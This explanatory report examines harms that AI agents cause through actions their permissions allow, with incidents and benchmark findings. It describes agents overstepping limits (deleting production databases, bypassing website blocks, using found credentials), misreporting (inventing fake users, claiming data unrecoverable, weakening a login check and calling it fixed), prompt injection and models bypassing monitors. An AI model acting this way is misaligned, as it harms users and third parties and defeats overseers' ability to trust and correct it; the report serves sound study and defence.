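# Detecting harms that violate neither explicit permissions nor known attack signatures

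## What is a harm that breaks no permission and matches no known attack?

Access control determines what each user and program in a computer system may do. For example, a clerk may be allowed to read the customer file but not change it. Such a rule is an enforced permission if the system checks it before letting an action run. Many organisations also scan for attacks using signatures, which are stored descriptions of known attacks, such as the bytes of a particular virus. A scanner compares files, events and text with its signatures and treats anything that matches none of them as normal. A monitor is any person, program or model that watches actions and can flag or block them, such as a scanner or a supervisor who reads the access log.

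Harm within permissions is damage done through actions that every enforced permission allows and that match no known attack pattern. A theft with even one forbidden step is excluded, because the access rules have a chance to stop it. Once somebody writes a signature for a trick, later uses of it are excluded too, even though they do the same damage. Whether a harm qualifies therefore depends on which permissions the system enforces and which signatures exist at the time.

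Harmful acts fall into four groups. An act breaks a permission if the system refuses it, or if it succeeds only by bypassing the permission check.

| | Matches a known attack pattern | Matches no known attack pattern |
|---|---|---|
| **Breaks an enforced permission** | An intruder uses a published exploit to get past a login page | An intruder uses a flaw that nobody has recorded to read a folder closed to him |
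| **Breaks no enforced permission** | An employee opens a well-known piece of ransomware, which encrypts files that the employee may edit | A police officer looks up a licence plate for money, in a database he is entitled to search |

Harm within permissions is the bottom right cell. The ransomware in the cell beside it also runs with the employee's own rights, so access control is no help there, but a scanner can recognise the file. The officer's search offers neither kind of handle. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, describes failures of this sort as formally authorised by the system's permissions and still contrary to what the organisation intended. (An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or an email account.)

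### The deleted branches

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's post about its coding agent, describes a small accident that illustrates the problem, adapted from an internal incident log. A branch is a separate line of work within a shared code repository. Local branches are stored on a programmer's own machine, and remote branches on a server that the whole team uses. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to select some of them, and issued a command to delete the matches.

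Anthropic does not say whose branches the agent deleted. Suppose several belonged to colleagues, the agent used the user's valid credentials, and the server lets any team member delete any branch. The deletions would then have broken no access rule, and they would have matched no attack signature, since programmers run the same delete command every day. But a colleague returning from leave could still find her work missing.

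Anthropic wants to block such a deletion because the request was vague, the action was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. None of these reasons involves a missing permission or a recognised attack.

### What the system enforces, what someone stated, what someone wanted

The user never said "leave my colleagues' branches alone". Even if he had, the server would still have deleted them, because it checks credentials, not instructions. People easily confuse what a system enforces, what someone stated, and what someone wanted but never said.

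*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) distinguishes technical permission, which means that the platform will not stop an action, from organisational delegation, which means that someone assigned the agent the work. A violation is any action that the platform permits but the instructions do not assign, and that changes the state of something. Kanchi's human example is an engineer with access to the live systems who restarts another team's service without being asked. Nothing blocked the engineer, but any workplace would call the restart an incident.

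In Kanchi's experiments, every agent gets a written record of the resources assigned to it, so D is explicit. Ordinary requests come with no such record, so *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts as authorised whatever the prompt allows "explicitly or implicitly". It defines an action as overeager if it falls outside that set and either changes something or reads from a place marked beforehand as sensitive, such as a folder of access keys. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files: two pieces of trash, two project files, and a backup that holds the only copy of some live credentials. A cautious agent deletes the trash and asks about the rest. In one version of the test, Claude Code completed the task by deleting everything, including the credentials.

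Qu and colleagues also measured how much stating the limit matters. They wrote pairs of prompts that were identical to the byte, except that one prompt in each pair included a block of text stating the scope of the user's consent. Claude Code overstepped in 0.0% of the paired scenarios with the block and 17.1% without it, although the user wanted the same thing in both versions. Qu and colleagues are reasonably wary of the zero, because they think that an agent given the limits stops inferring them and simply matches its actions against the text.

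Measuring unspoken wishes is awkward because somebody has to write them down first. The benchmark's designers did that for each scenario, but in ordinary use nobody has. A second round of annotation on 50 samples gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is decent agreement, though even careful annotators disagreed on some cases.

### Van Buren v. United States

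An action can stay within the enforced limit and still break the other two. In the best-known human case, which reached the US Supreme Court, Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his valid credentials to search a law-enforcement database for licence-plate information for personal profit. Department policy allowed him to use the database only for law-enforcement purposes.

Prosecutors relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, which makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by "exceeding authorized access". Van Buren plainly had authorisation to log in, so the case depended on the second phrase. The Act defines it as using authorised access to obtain or alter information that one "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". The parties disagreed about the word "so". The government read it as "in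 that manner or circumstance", which meant that a forbidden purpose took away the entitlement. Van Buren's lawyers said that it referred only to the means, a computer that one is authorised to access.

On June 3, 2021, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Van Buren. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the majority held that a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to him, such as particular files, folders or databases. An improper motive is not enough. A person who is allowed to open Folder Y does not violate this provision by opening it for a bad reason, but he may well violate it by getting into Folder X, to which he has no access. The majority described the test as "a gates-up-or-down inquiry". It also objected that the government's reading would cover every written limit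 on the circumstances of access, including limits in private agreements.

Justice Thomas, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Alito, thought that entitlement depends on circumstances, so the stated limit matters. He compared this to trespass on land, where a person allowed to enter for one purpose is a trespasser if they enter for another.

In a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether only technical restrictions can close the "gate" or whether contracts and policies can too. The legal limit on access may therefore not match the limit the software enforces. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of an employer who forbids all access to the games folder but doesn't put a password on it. An employee who opens the folder to play solitaire might in theory break the law, although other passages in the opinion suggest otherwise.

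The decision settled the reach of one criminal statute. It did not make the search acceptable, and Van Buren lost his job. Laws on trade secrets and health records, among others, cover some insider conduct. But an employee who is allowed to open business records for billing does not violate the Act by opening them to sell to a competitor. A detector has much the same difficulty as the prosecutors did, because an honest search and a paid one can leave identical log entries.

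The case also shows the need to specify whose wishes "what someone wanted" refers to. Van Buren did what he himself wanted, but went against his department's wishes. In the case of the deleted branches, the agent went against wishes that included the user's own.

### Where such harm comes from

Harm within permissions has at least five sources:

- A malicious insider uses his own access for his own ends, as Van Buren did.
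- An overeager agent, trying to help with a harmless task, takes a step that the user never sanctioned, such as using a credential it happened to find.
- A person or an agent makes an honest mistake about the blast radius, the set of things an action can affect, and takes a shared resource for a test copy.
- A hijacked agent follows instructions that an attacker planted in material it reads (prompt injection); *AIRGuard* (2026) describes the failure as treating attacker-influenced content as sufficient justification for an action.
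- Many harmless acts add up, as when a misconfigured price-monitoring agent, an example in *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it for everybody else.

Only the insider and the attacker behind the hijacked agent intend harm, so a detector built to find hostile intent would miss the other three cases. Anthropic names one more possibility, a misaligned model that pursues its own goal, which is roughly the machine counterpart of the malicious insider. When it published the post, the company said it did not see this in practice.

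The log often won't show which source caused the harm. Anthropic attributes the branch deletion to overeagerness, but its example of an honest mistake is an agent that wrongly believes somebody else's branch is its own, and the delete command would look the same in either case. Intention also comes in degrees. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) sorted more than 200 recorded AI incidents into intentional and unintentional harm, but warned that many real cases fall in between, such as when a developer recklessly disregards easily foreseeable damage.

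Sources can also combine in ways that hide the person responsible. In one of Kanchi's simulations, two agents compete to finish separate software releases, and each is technically able to cancel the other's jobs. Kanchi varied the agents' list of candidate actions. When the list left out actions against the rival, none of three models interfered in any episode, although the tool for doing so remained available. When the list included them, together with a competitive reward and a statement of what the agent stood to gain, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 episodes. An insider who controls only that list could therefore cause the damage, which would be logged under the agent's name. Kanchi calls this attribution laundering. It can also happen without anyone planning it, because a careless choice of default settings can produce the same list.

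### Harm compared with what?

An action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Comparing their situation before and after the action is simpler but can give the wrong answer, as Kanchi's second simulation illustrates. Two agents each handle one security incident with a deadline, and each needs a turn in a shared slot that goes to the most severe incident first. Kanchi first simulated a policy that respects the legitimate priorities, and both incidents finished with two rounds to spare. A missed deadline in the experiment is therefore an avoidable loss, even though nobody destroyed anything and the incident merely stays open.

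An agent can cause that loss by tampering with the other's incident, which is outside its assignment, or by exaggerating the severity of its own incident to take the slot. Kanchi tried two defences that kept every agent to its assigned resources. Both blocked all tampering, and avoidable missed deadlines in this setting fell from 15 and 14 in 40 episodes to at most 1 in 40. Neither defence detected the exaggeration, because each agent may set the severity of its own incident, so an agent could still cause the loss that way.

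Nobody can replay real events without the action, so the comparison is partly a guess. The same delete command can cause very different losses. If the colleague has a copy of her branch on her laptop, she loses a few minutes. If a scheduled job would have removed the branch the next morning anyway, she loses a day in which she might have rescued it. If there is no copy and no scheduled job, she may lose weeks of work.

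The comparison is harder when harm builds up over many acts. Hoffmann requires a direct link between a system's behaviour and the damage before she counts an event as AI harm, which is sensible for a single deletion. But removing any one of the price monitor's million queries would leave the other customers no better off. To see their loss, we have to remove the whole series.

Those customers never dealt with the agent or its owner. Harm within permissions may fall on the owner, like the user whose only copy of the credentials disappeared, or on a third party, like the colleagues whose branches were deleted. A third party may not be able to find out whom to complain to. In the price-monitoring example, the company under load sees the traffic but cannot identify the account behind it. The public can also be harmed, and Hoffmann notes that some broad harms, such as the effects of over-reliance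 on AI in education, rarely show up as separate incidents. So the person who grants a permission is often not the one harmed by its use. Even if the user had read the list of branches and approved the deletion, his colleagues would have lost just as much.

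## Where have such harms happened, and how often do AI agents cause them?

In many of the publicly known cases, a coding agent doing routine work deleted live data. In July 2026, software engineer Bruno Lemos asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to generate sample data for local testing. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports, the agent ran the project's tests and then cleaned up with a command that empties the users table and every table that depends on it. The project's test settings pointed to the live database, so the agent had working credentials for it, and Lemos lost his production data.

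Clearing tables after a test is ordinary practice, and the address came from the project's own settings, so the action broke no access rules and matched no attack signature. The investor Matt Shumer had a similar accident with the same model. He gave it a cleanup task in a high-autonomy mode, and a helper agent got a folder path wrong. The resulting command deleted most of his home directory before he could stop it. OpenAI later confirmed reports of unauthorised file deletions and said it was adding safeguards.

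### Replit, PocketOS, Amazon and OpenClaw

Nothing in the report suggests that Lemos warned the agent about the live database, but Jason Lemkin had warned his agent many times. In July 2025, Lemkin, an investor, was using Replit's coding agent to build a software prototype on top of a database of business contacts. Huang (2026) retells the story from Fortune's report in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*. Lemkin wrote his key constraints in capital letters, but nothing in the system stopped the agent from deleting records. On the ninth day it deleted 1,206 of them, invented four thousand fake users to cover the gap, and told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered, although it could.

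In April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude, was working on a migration for the company PocketOS. According to Qu and colleagues' summary of the account by Jer Crane, who reported the incident, the agent could run a destructive database operation without anyone confirming it, and it erased the production database. This also erased the backups, because they were on the same storage volume. Crane said this took nine seconds.

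The cause of Amazon's case is more disputed. In 2025, the company told its engineers to do at least four fifths of each week's work with its AI coding tool. A few weeks later, by Huang's account, the tool chose to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment to fix a problem, and a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) followed. The engineers had authorised the tool to help with coding, but nobody had asked it to make that choice. According to *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, a list of such cases by the software vendor Oso, AWS blamed a failure of user access control, not the AI's autonomy, and responded with mandatory peer review, tighter permissions and more training.

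The two accounts are compatible. If somebody's access was too broad, the deletion passed every system check, so it was a harm within permissions. Amazon's account suggests a simple remedy, since a narrower permission might have prevented the outage, but someone would have had to notice beforehand that the permission was too broad.

In the last of the four cases, a researcher at Meta named Yue gave OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, access to her email inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. OpenClaw's memory system dropped that instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. The stop commands she sent from her phone had no effect, so she had to end the process by hand.

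Lemkin and Yue both stated their limits clearly. Their cases are a reason for caution about the earlier result that a coding agent never overstepped when its prompt spelled out the user's consent. An agent has little time to lose an instruction in a short test, whereas Lemkin's project had run for more than a week.

### A keyboard for sale in Toronto

Another case caused little harm, but it is unusually clear what the user had permitted. Meta released Muse, a personal assistant, in the United States on September 22, 2026. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let it answer messages about a keyboard he was selling on Facebook Marketplace. When Muse asked whether to allow its messages once or permanently, he chose "Allow Always". According to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, Muse could from then on send messages from a prepared template, which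 included the pickup address Robb had entered.

Muse accepted a low offer from a buyer called Usman and sent him Robb's home address. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reports, from Robb's screenshots, that Usman reached the building at about 9:15 pm, received the automatic reply "Yep I'm here!" at 9:27, and left at 9:38. Robb wasn't there and didn't know about the sale. Usman had brought his wife and daughter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. The incident exposed Robb's address to a stranger, wasted the family's evening, and left Robb with a negative rating.

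Robb at first said he had never approved any of this. After going through the logs with Meta's staff, he added the detail about "Allow Always", but he had still expected Muse to check with him before it accepted an offer. Meta said its review found no breach of his privacy settings. Both may be right, because the permission covered sending messages, and people on Marketplace agree to a sale, give out an address and claim to be at home by sending messages. Robb thought he was allowing Muse to send messages without also allowing it to do these things.

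### Why Hugging Face and Medicare are different

Two of the most publicised incidents of 2026 fall mostly outside this subject. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had got into systems owned by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Mint reports that they exploited vulnerabilities to get in, so they broke enforced permissions. The other incident, in Australia, is closer to the subject. On June 18, an OpenAI agent researching public healthcare spending got past blocks on a government website and into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* stresses that the task was ordinary research. The agent was overeager in much the same way as the one that deleted the branches, but the blocks were access restrictions, and they gave the site's owners a chance to stop it. OpenAI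 said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records.

Some cases are borderline. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded unsanctioned real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs of its cybersecurity tests. In the most serious cases, an agent created fake identities and tried to persuade the human maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Anyone may propose a change to such a project, so the proposal itself need not break an access rule, but it resembles known attacks on software suppliers.

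*OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (IT-Online, 2026) lists a clearer example from OpenAI's September 2026 disclosures. A user asked for the names of large lakes, with a browser citation. The agent worked out the correct answer from a file, then uploaded the file to the internet without asking the user, so that it would have something to cite. In another case, a model used an exposed access key that it had found in a public repository. This case is harder to classify because a server that accepts a key has not denied access, but nobody had issued this key to the model.

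### OverEager-Bench

Incidents cannot show how often agents overstep, because nobody reports the cleanups that went well. Qu and colleagues therefore built OverEager-Bench, a set of 500 scenarios with harmless requests. They ran it about 7,500 times on four coding agents (Claude Code, OpenHands, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) with six underlying models. In slightly simplified notation, their definition of an overeager action *op*, given earlier in words, is:

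*op* ∉ A, and (ΔW(*op*) ≠ ∅ or ΔR(*op*) ∩ S ≠ ∅)

A is the set of authorised actions, ΔW is whatever an action changes, ΔR is whatever it reads, and S is the list of sensitive places. In the scenario with the untidy folder, deleting the credentials backup, .env.old, is overeager because the deletion is outside A and changes the file system. Three of the four products deleted the file in the runs that Qu and colleagues use to illustrate the scenario. Searching the user's command history for a password is also overeager because it reads from S, even though it changes nothing. An agent that says it will delete a file but doesn't is not overeager.

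Each scenario contains traps, which are forbidden outcomes defined before the run. A program checks for them in a record of the agent's commands and tool calls and in snapshots of the files taken before and after the run. To make sure the traps measured caution, the designers first ran three scripts through every scenario, one cautious, one moderate and one overeager. They kept a scenario only if the cautious script set off fewer traps than the overeager one.

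Deletion is one of 24 types of overreach in the set. In one run, the user asked Claude Code to make a failing test of an admin page pass. The agent rewrote the login check to let everyone through, left a comment in place of the real check, and reported the problem as fixed. In another, the user asked for a deployment, and the agent found a database password in the command history and used it. The deployment succeeded, so a user who looked only at the result would have been satisfied.

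The table shows the share of runs with at least one overeager action for the three models that Qu and colleagues tested in all four products.

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

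How often an agent oversteps depends more on the product than on the model. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code but only 1.1% inside OpenHands, even though OpenHands completed slightly more tasks. Qu and colleagues describe OpenHands as a product that asks before continuing, with rates from 0.2% to 4.5%, and the other three products, including Claude Code, as permissive, with rates from 5.4% to 27.7%.

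That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The testers switched off interactive confirmation in every product, including OpenHands, so some other part of OpenHands's design may be responsible. OpenHands also caused harm. In one run, it deleted a folder containing a "do not delete" notice after classifying the contents as leftovers.

The program that scores the runs also raises some false alarms. Two people re-examined 50 runs, including 25 that the program had flagged, and their verdict upheld 19 of the 25 flags. That is a precision (the share of alarms that concern real harm) of 0.76. All six false alarms came from one type of scenario. Removing that type from a repeat run of Claude Code with GLM-4.6 would lower the rate from 12.4% to roughly 10.5%, so the false alarms don't account for much of the total.

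### What the paired prompts show

The rise from 0.0% to 17.1% comes from a separate set of 76 scenarios and was measured with Claude Code running GLM-4.6 rather than an Anthropic model. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8% when the consent block was removed. The rate rose for all three models tested, and in each case the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

A benchmark can suppress the behaviour it is meant to measure. Writing the authorised scope into the prompt makes verdicts clearer because it settles what the user allowed. But the agent reads the prompt too, so the result is reassuring only about a situation that ordinary users rarely create.

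The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Qu and colleagues chose the 76 scenarios by hand as a sensitive group and treat 17.1 points as an upper bound. One of the figures also changed from 21.1% to 6.6% between two versions of the set. In the main benchmark, where the wording, folder size and other features also varied, GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of scenarios that said nothing about scope and still overstepped in 11.8% of those that explicitly ruled something out. That 2.6-point gap could be due to chance.

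### Errors and carefully chosen wording

OverEager-Bench gives agents tasks that they can finish without overstepping. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents respond to seven simulated everyday errors, such as a missing file, a web page that no longer exists and a site that limits the number of requests. Nobody was trying to trick the agent. Of 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (64.85%) contained at least one unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity.

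In one run, a site kept refusing requests for a data file. The agent widened its search, found the site owner's email address on his CV, and used a simulated mail tool to send him an unsolicited request. When Jha and colleagues applied the same grading to 406 successful runs without an error, they found two low-severity behaviours, one medium-severity behaviour and no high-severity ones. So the grading doesn't simply penalise normal work, and errors seem to trigger these behaviours.

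The 64.85% covers more than harm within permissions. It includes emails to strangers, which the agent had the tools to send, but also attempts to get round network blocks, which belong with the Medicare case. It counts false claims about results too, along with behaviour that was planned but never carried out. The disclosure figure may matter more for detection. The agents' final reports left out about half of the medium- and high-severity behaviours, and even 41.0% of those that succeeded.

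Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, studied computer-use agents, which operate a desktop much as a person does. They took 66 harmless tasks from an existing benchmark and had a language model suggest plausible harms for each, along with small changes of wording that would make those harms more likely. This produced 361 starting points. They then ran the agent on each new wording and revised it up to ten times based on what the agent did, while other models checked that the request still sounded realistic and harmless. In one example, a user asks for a new account with limited rights, and the agent switches on password logins for the whole system, which makes every account easier to attack.

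The search succeeded for up to 72.5% of the starting points with Claude 4.5 Haiku on operating-system tasks, and for 81.6% with OpenAI's Operator. For these two agents, the team used only tasks that had caused no harm in five runs with the original wording. Human checkers confirmed 79.5% of a sample of harms that the automatic judge flagged. With Haiku, about one in ten starting points led to harm of high or critical severity.

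These percentages measure how often a determined search finds a harmful wording, and they are weak evidence of how often a user would stumble on one. In a more informative transfer test, Jones and colleagues took 117 wordings that had worked on one of two Claude models and gave each to seven other agents three times. Between 35.0% and 53.8% of the wordings caused harm at least once, so the weaknesses are not unique to the agent on which the search ran. Recurring patterns included vague requests to clean up that led agents to delete too much.

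### From the laboratory to real use

The rate at which agents overstep in a laboratory test depends on how often the designers gave them an opportunity to do so. Suppose that one real task in fifty contains something like the .env.old file, and that agents overstep in 10.8% of those tasks, which is the benchmark's overall mean. The rate across all real tasks would then be about 0.2%. Qu and colleagues measured the 10.8%, but not how often real tasks contain such opportunities. Their figures are therefore useful for comparing products under the same conditions, but a poor basis for predicting how many databases agents will delete next year.

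A detector's designer needs to know the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful before any detector is applied. The closest figures come from transcripts of real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* evaluated 8,600 transcripts from its authors' own coding agents and the public dataset SWE-chat. In 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, an agent seriously weakened some form of monitoring or review without the user's permission, and in 1.8% it seriously oversold its success. Neither category covers deletions. Because a session contains many actions, the base rate per action for these behaviours would be lower.

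Other projects collect incidents but not the total number of agent runs, so they can't show how often incidents happen. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention. Eighteen come from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents that accompany its models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. This split probably reflects which companies publish incidents more than which companies' agents misbehave.

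The list also omits some of the harms described here and includes incidents of other kinds. METR scores how far an agent *knowingly* exceeded its scope, so the list would exclude an honest mistake like the one that lost Lemos his data but include an escape from a sealed test environment. No agent on the list effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But METR says it cannot rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

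Larger collections rely on user reports. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 unverified reports from public posts. A language model labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness and 17.2% as destructive actions, with some reports in both groups, and 6.6% as unauthorised access. If those labels are roughly right, users complain about overeager agents much more often than about unauthorised access. Most reports (78.8%) describe no real damage or a recoverable loss, while 3.4% describe something irreversible or critical.

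The Loss of Control Observatory, a project backed by the British government, counted more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June. The count depends on people posting about incidents on X, and most of this year's posts came from software developers, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). A rise in the count could therefore reflect worse behaviour, more use or more posting. In one of the Observatory's cases, an OpenClaw agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a popular gym class to get its own user a place. The stranger would have had little reason to suspect an AI agent, so could hardly have reported one.

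The AI companies hold far more data than any of these projects. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models bypassed monitors and guardrails during internal safety tests. The companies have not published most of the results, and most of the incidents have caused no known tangible harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that incident reporting relies mostly on public information, which leaves out an agent's reasoning and browsing history. A post about an agent deleting a database rarely even lists the permissions the agent held at the time, so readers can't tell whether an access rule failed or the agent acted within its permissions.

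## Why do permissions and approval prompts let them through?

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, described access control as a table, which he called an access matrix. Each row belongs to a subject, such as a user's account or a running program. Each column belongs to an object that needs protection, such as a file. The cell where they meet lists the subject's rights over the object, such as reading or deleting it. When a program asks to read a file, the system looks up the cell and refuses the request if "read" isn't there. If A[*s*, *o*] stands for the rights of subject *s* over object *o*, the check on a right *r* is:

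check(*s*, *o*, *r*) = allow if *r* ∈ A[*s*, *o*], otherwise deny

For the deleted branches, part of the matrix might look like this, still assuming that the server lets any team member delete any branch.

| | Branches on the user's laptop | Colleague's branch on the server | Payroll database |
|---|---|---|---|
| **User's account** | read, write, delete | read, write, delete | none |
| **Colleague's account** | none | read, write, delete | none |
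| **Payroll clerk's account** | none | none | read, write |

The agent has no row of its own and works with the user's credentials, so the system looks up its requests in the user's row. First, the agent lists the branches on the server, which requires the right to read them, and the check returns "allow". Then it writes a pattern to select the old ones, which triggers no check because it touches no protected object. Finally, it sends the delete command, and the server looks up "delete" for each matching branch and gets "allow" every time. The agent made its mistake when selecting the branches, the only step without a check.

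Lampson wrote that the original motive for protection was to keep one user's "malice or error" from harming other users. The branch deletion is such an error. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, likewise counted a change to information as unauthorised if it goes against the wishes of the person who controls the information, and warned that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user. The founders of the field therefore had such harms in mind, but an access matrix can hold only rights, and somebody has to translate people's wishes into rights beforehand.

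### Identical inputs

The deletion is one case of a general problem, which a short argument brings out:

1. A permission check is a function of its inputs. If the subject, object, right and matrix are the same, so is the answer.
2. A harmful run and a harmless run can present the same inputs at every check.
3. Therefore the system must either allow both runs or block both.

The first premise is true by construction. (A designer could add a random element, but tossing a coin wouldn't separate the harmful runs from the harmless ones either.)

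The same permitted action can be harmless in one situation and harmful in another. Suppose a user asks his agent to clean up old branches. If his team has agreed to delete all the old branches on the server, the agent can delete them there as he intended. If nobody has agreed to anything and he means only the copies on his laptop, the same command from the same account deletes branches he meant to keep. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that involves only reading, in which an agent with the right to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links. Similarly, Van Buren's paid search of a licence plate used the same access as an honest search of that plate would.

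Some rights have both a good use and a bad one, but not all do. A programmer has no honest reason to open the payroll database, so denying him access blocks no legitimate work. Rights with both uses are harder to restrict. If one branch deletion in a thousand is a mistake, a server that blocks them all also blocks 999 legitimate deletions, and most teams would rather risk the mistake.

Shi and colleagues also prove that no program can decide in advance, for every possible agent, whether the agent will ever violate a fixed set of permissions. Their proof uses an agent that simulates another program and performs a forbidden deletion if and only if that program finishes. Predicting the deletion would require solving the halting problem, which is impossible in general.

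Harm within permissions gets through because no rule forbids it, so even perfect prediction of rule violations wouldn't stop it. The theorem about predicting violations is correct, but it doesn't explain this. A system can also enforce its rules without prediction, for example by refusing a forbidden deletion when the agent attempts it.

### Could the check use more inputs?

One could reply that premise 2 depends on which inputs the check has. Two runs with the same subject, object and right may differ in the time of day, the owner of the branch, or the wording of the user's request. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed richer conditions, such as allowing a file to be opened only on weekdays between 9 and 4, or requiring two users to agree before anyone modifies it.

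If the server recorded who created each branch and let only the creator delete it, the agent could not have deleted the colleagues' work. But the same rule would stop the team from tidying up after a colleague who had left the company, so somebody would have to write an exception, and perhaps more later. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) recalls an operating system at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, whose rule for opening a file grew until it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". Each clause that widened access made some previously secure program insecure, and each clause that narrowed it broke a legitimate program.

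An extra input must also differ between the harmful run and the harmless one, and the system must have it before the action runs. The creator of a branch meets both conditions, but an officer's reason for searching a licence plate doesn't, because only the officer knows it. The department could require a case number, but a dishonest officer can look one up.

Like the self-reported severities in Kanchi's simulation, the case number also raises the problem of who supplies the input. Much of an AI agent's context comes from documents and web pages that anyone may have written. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent systems, argue that such material may inform a decision but cannot authorise anything. For example, a trusted directory can supply the address of a recipient the user has already approved, but neither the directory nor a sentence in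 a retrieved document can approve a new recipient.

Shi and colleagues point out that a harmless-looking command, such as listing the files in a folder, may prepare for a later command that deletes them. Even a check that considers the context of the current step has to judge the listing before the deletion command exists.

Extra inputs can still be useful. Rules about purpose and data flow use some of them, and a model that compares each action with the user's request uses many more. But each added input makes the check rely more on somebody's interpretation of the facts, so it loses some of the certainty that made a simple lookup attractive.

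### Least privilege

A different response is to grant fewer rights. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program and user should have only the rights needed for the job. They recommended this mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens an investigation, because fewer programs could have misused any given right.

Least privilege would have prevented some of the accidents described earlier. For example, if Bruno Lemos's test settings had contained a password that worked only for a local copy of his database, the agent's cleanup command would have emptied the copy instead of the original.

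The principle of least privilege doesn't help when the job needs a dangerous right. Cleaning up old branches, for example, requires the right to delete branches. The user could have limited that right to the branches on his laptop, which would have saved his colleagues' work. But he would first have had to notice that his request was ambiguous, in which case he could have worded it better.

Permissions are also hard to set because nobody can foresee everything a job will need. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records and send it to a designated recipient. It can process the records on the company's own computers or use an outside service, which means disclosing them to another company. The rights an agent needs depend on its plan, which it chooses or revises after receiving those rights. A grant that covers every reasonable plan will include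 rights that most plans don't need.

Some systems avoid granting unneeded rights by waiting for the agent to propose a plan and then granting only the rights it requires. MiniScope, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, selects permissions this way. But if the plan is mistaken, the system still grants the rights to carry it out. If the agent wrongly plans to delete the branches on the server, the least privilege for that plan includes the right to delete them.

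A permission can also go out of date. Zhou and Zhang mention a message that waits in a queue while the recipient's contact details change, and a retry that repeats an operation because no confirmation arrived. Both can do harm even though the permission was right when someone gave it.

### The confused deputy

Hardy's article describes how Tymshare lost its billing records. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler had to update a file of usage statistics there, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, which covered the billing file, so the compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing records.

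The user had no authority to write to the billing file, and the compiler could do so only because of a licence it held for recording statistics. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted with authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and had "no way of expressing" which one to use for a given request.

Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that both identify an object and permit its use. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler a ticket for the debugging file, and he couldn't have given it one for the billing file because he had none.

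An AI agent that acts with its user's credentials is in a similar position, because it reads emails and web pages from people who have none of the user's rights. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user asked only for a summary. The finance agent then calls the payment service with a valid credential. The payment goes through because the service can verify the credential but has no information about the email.

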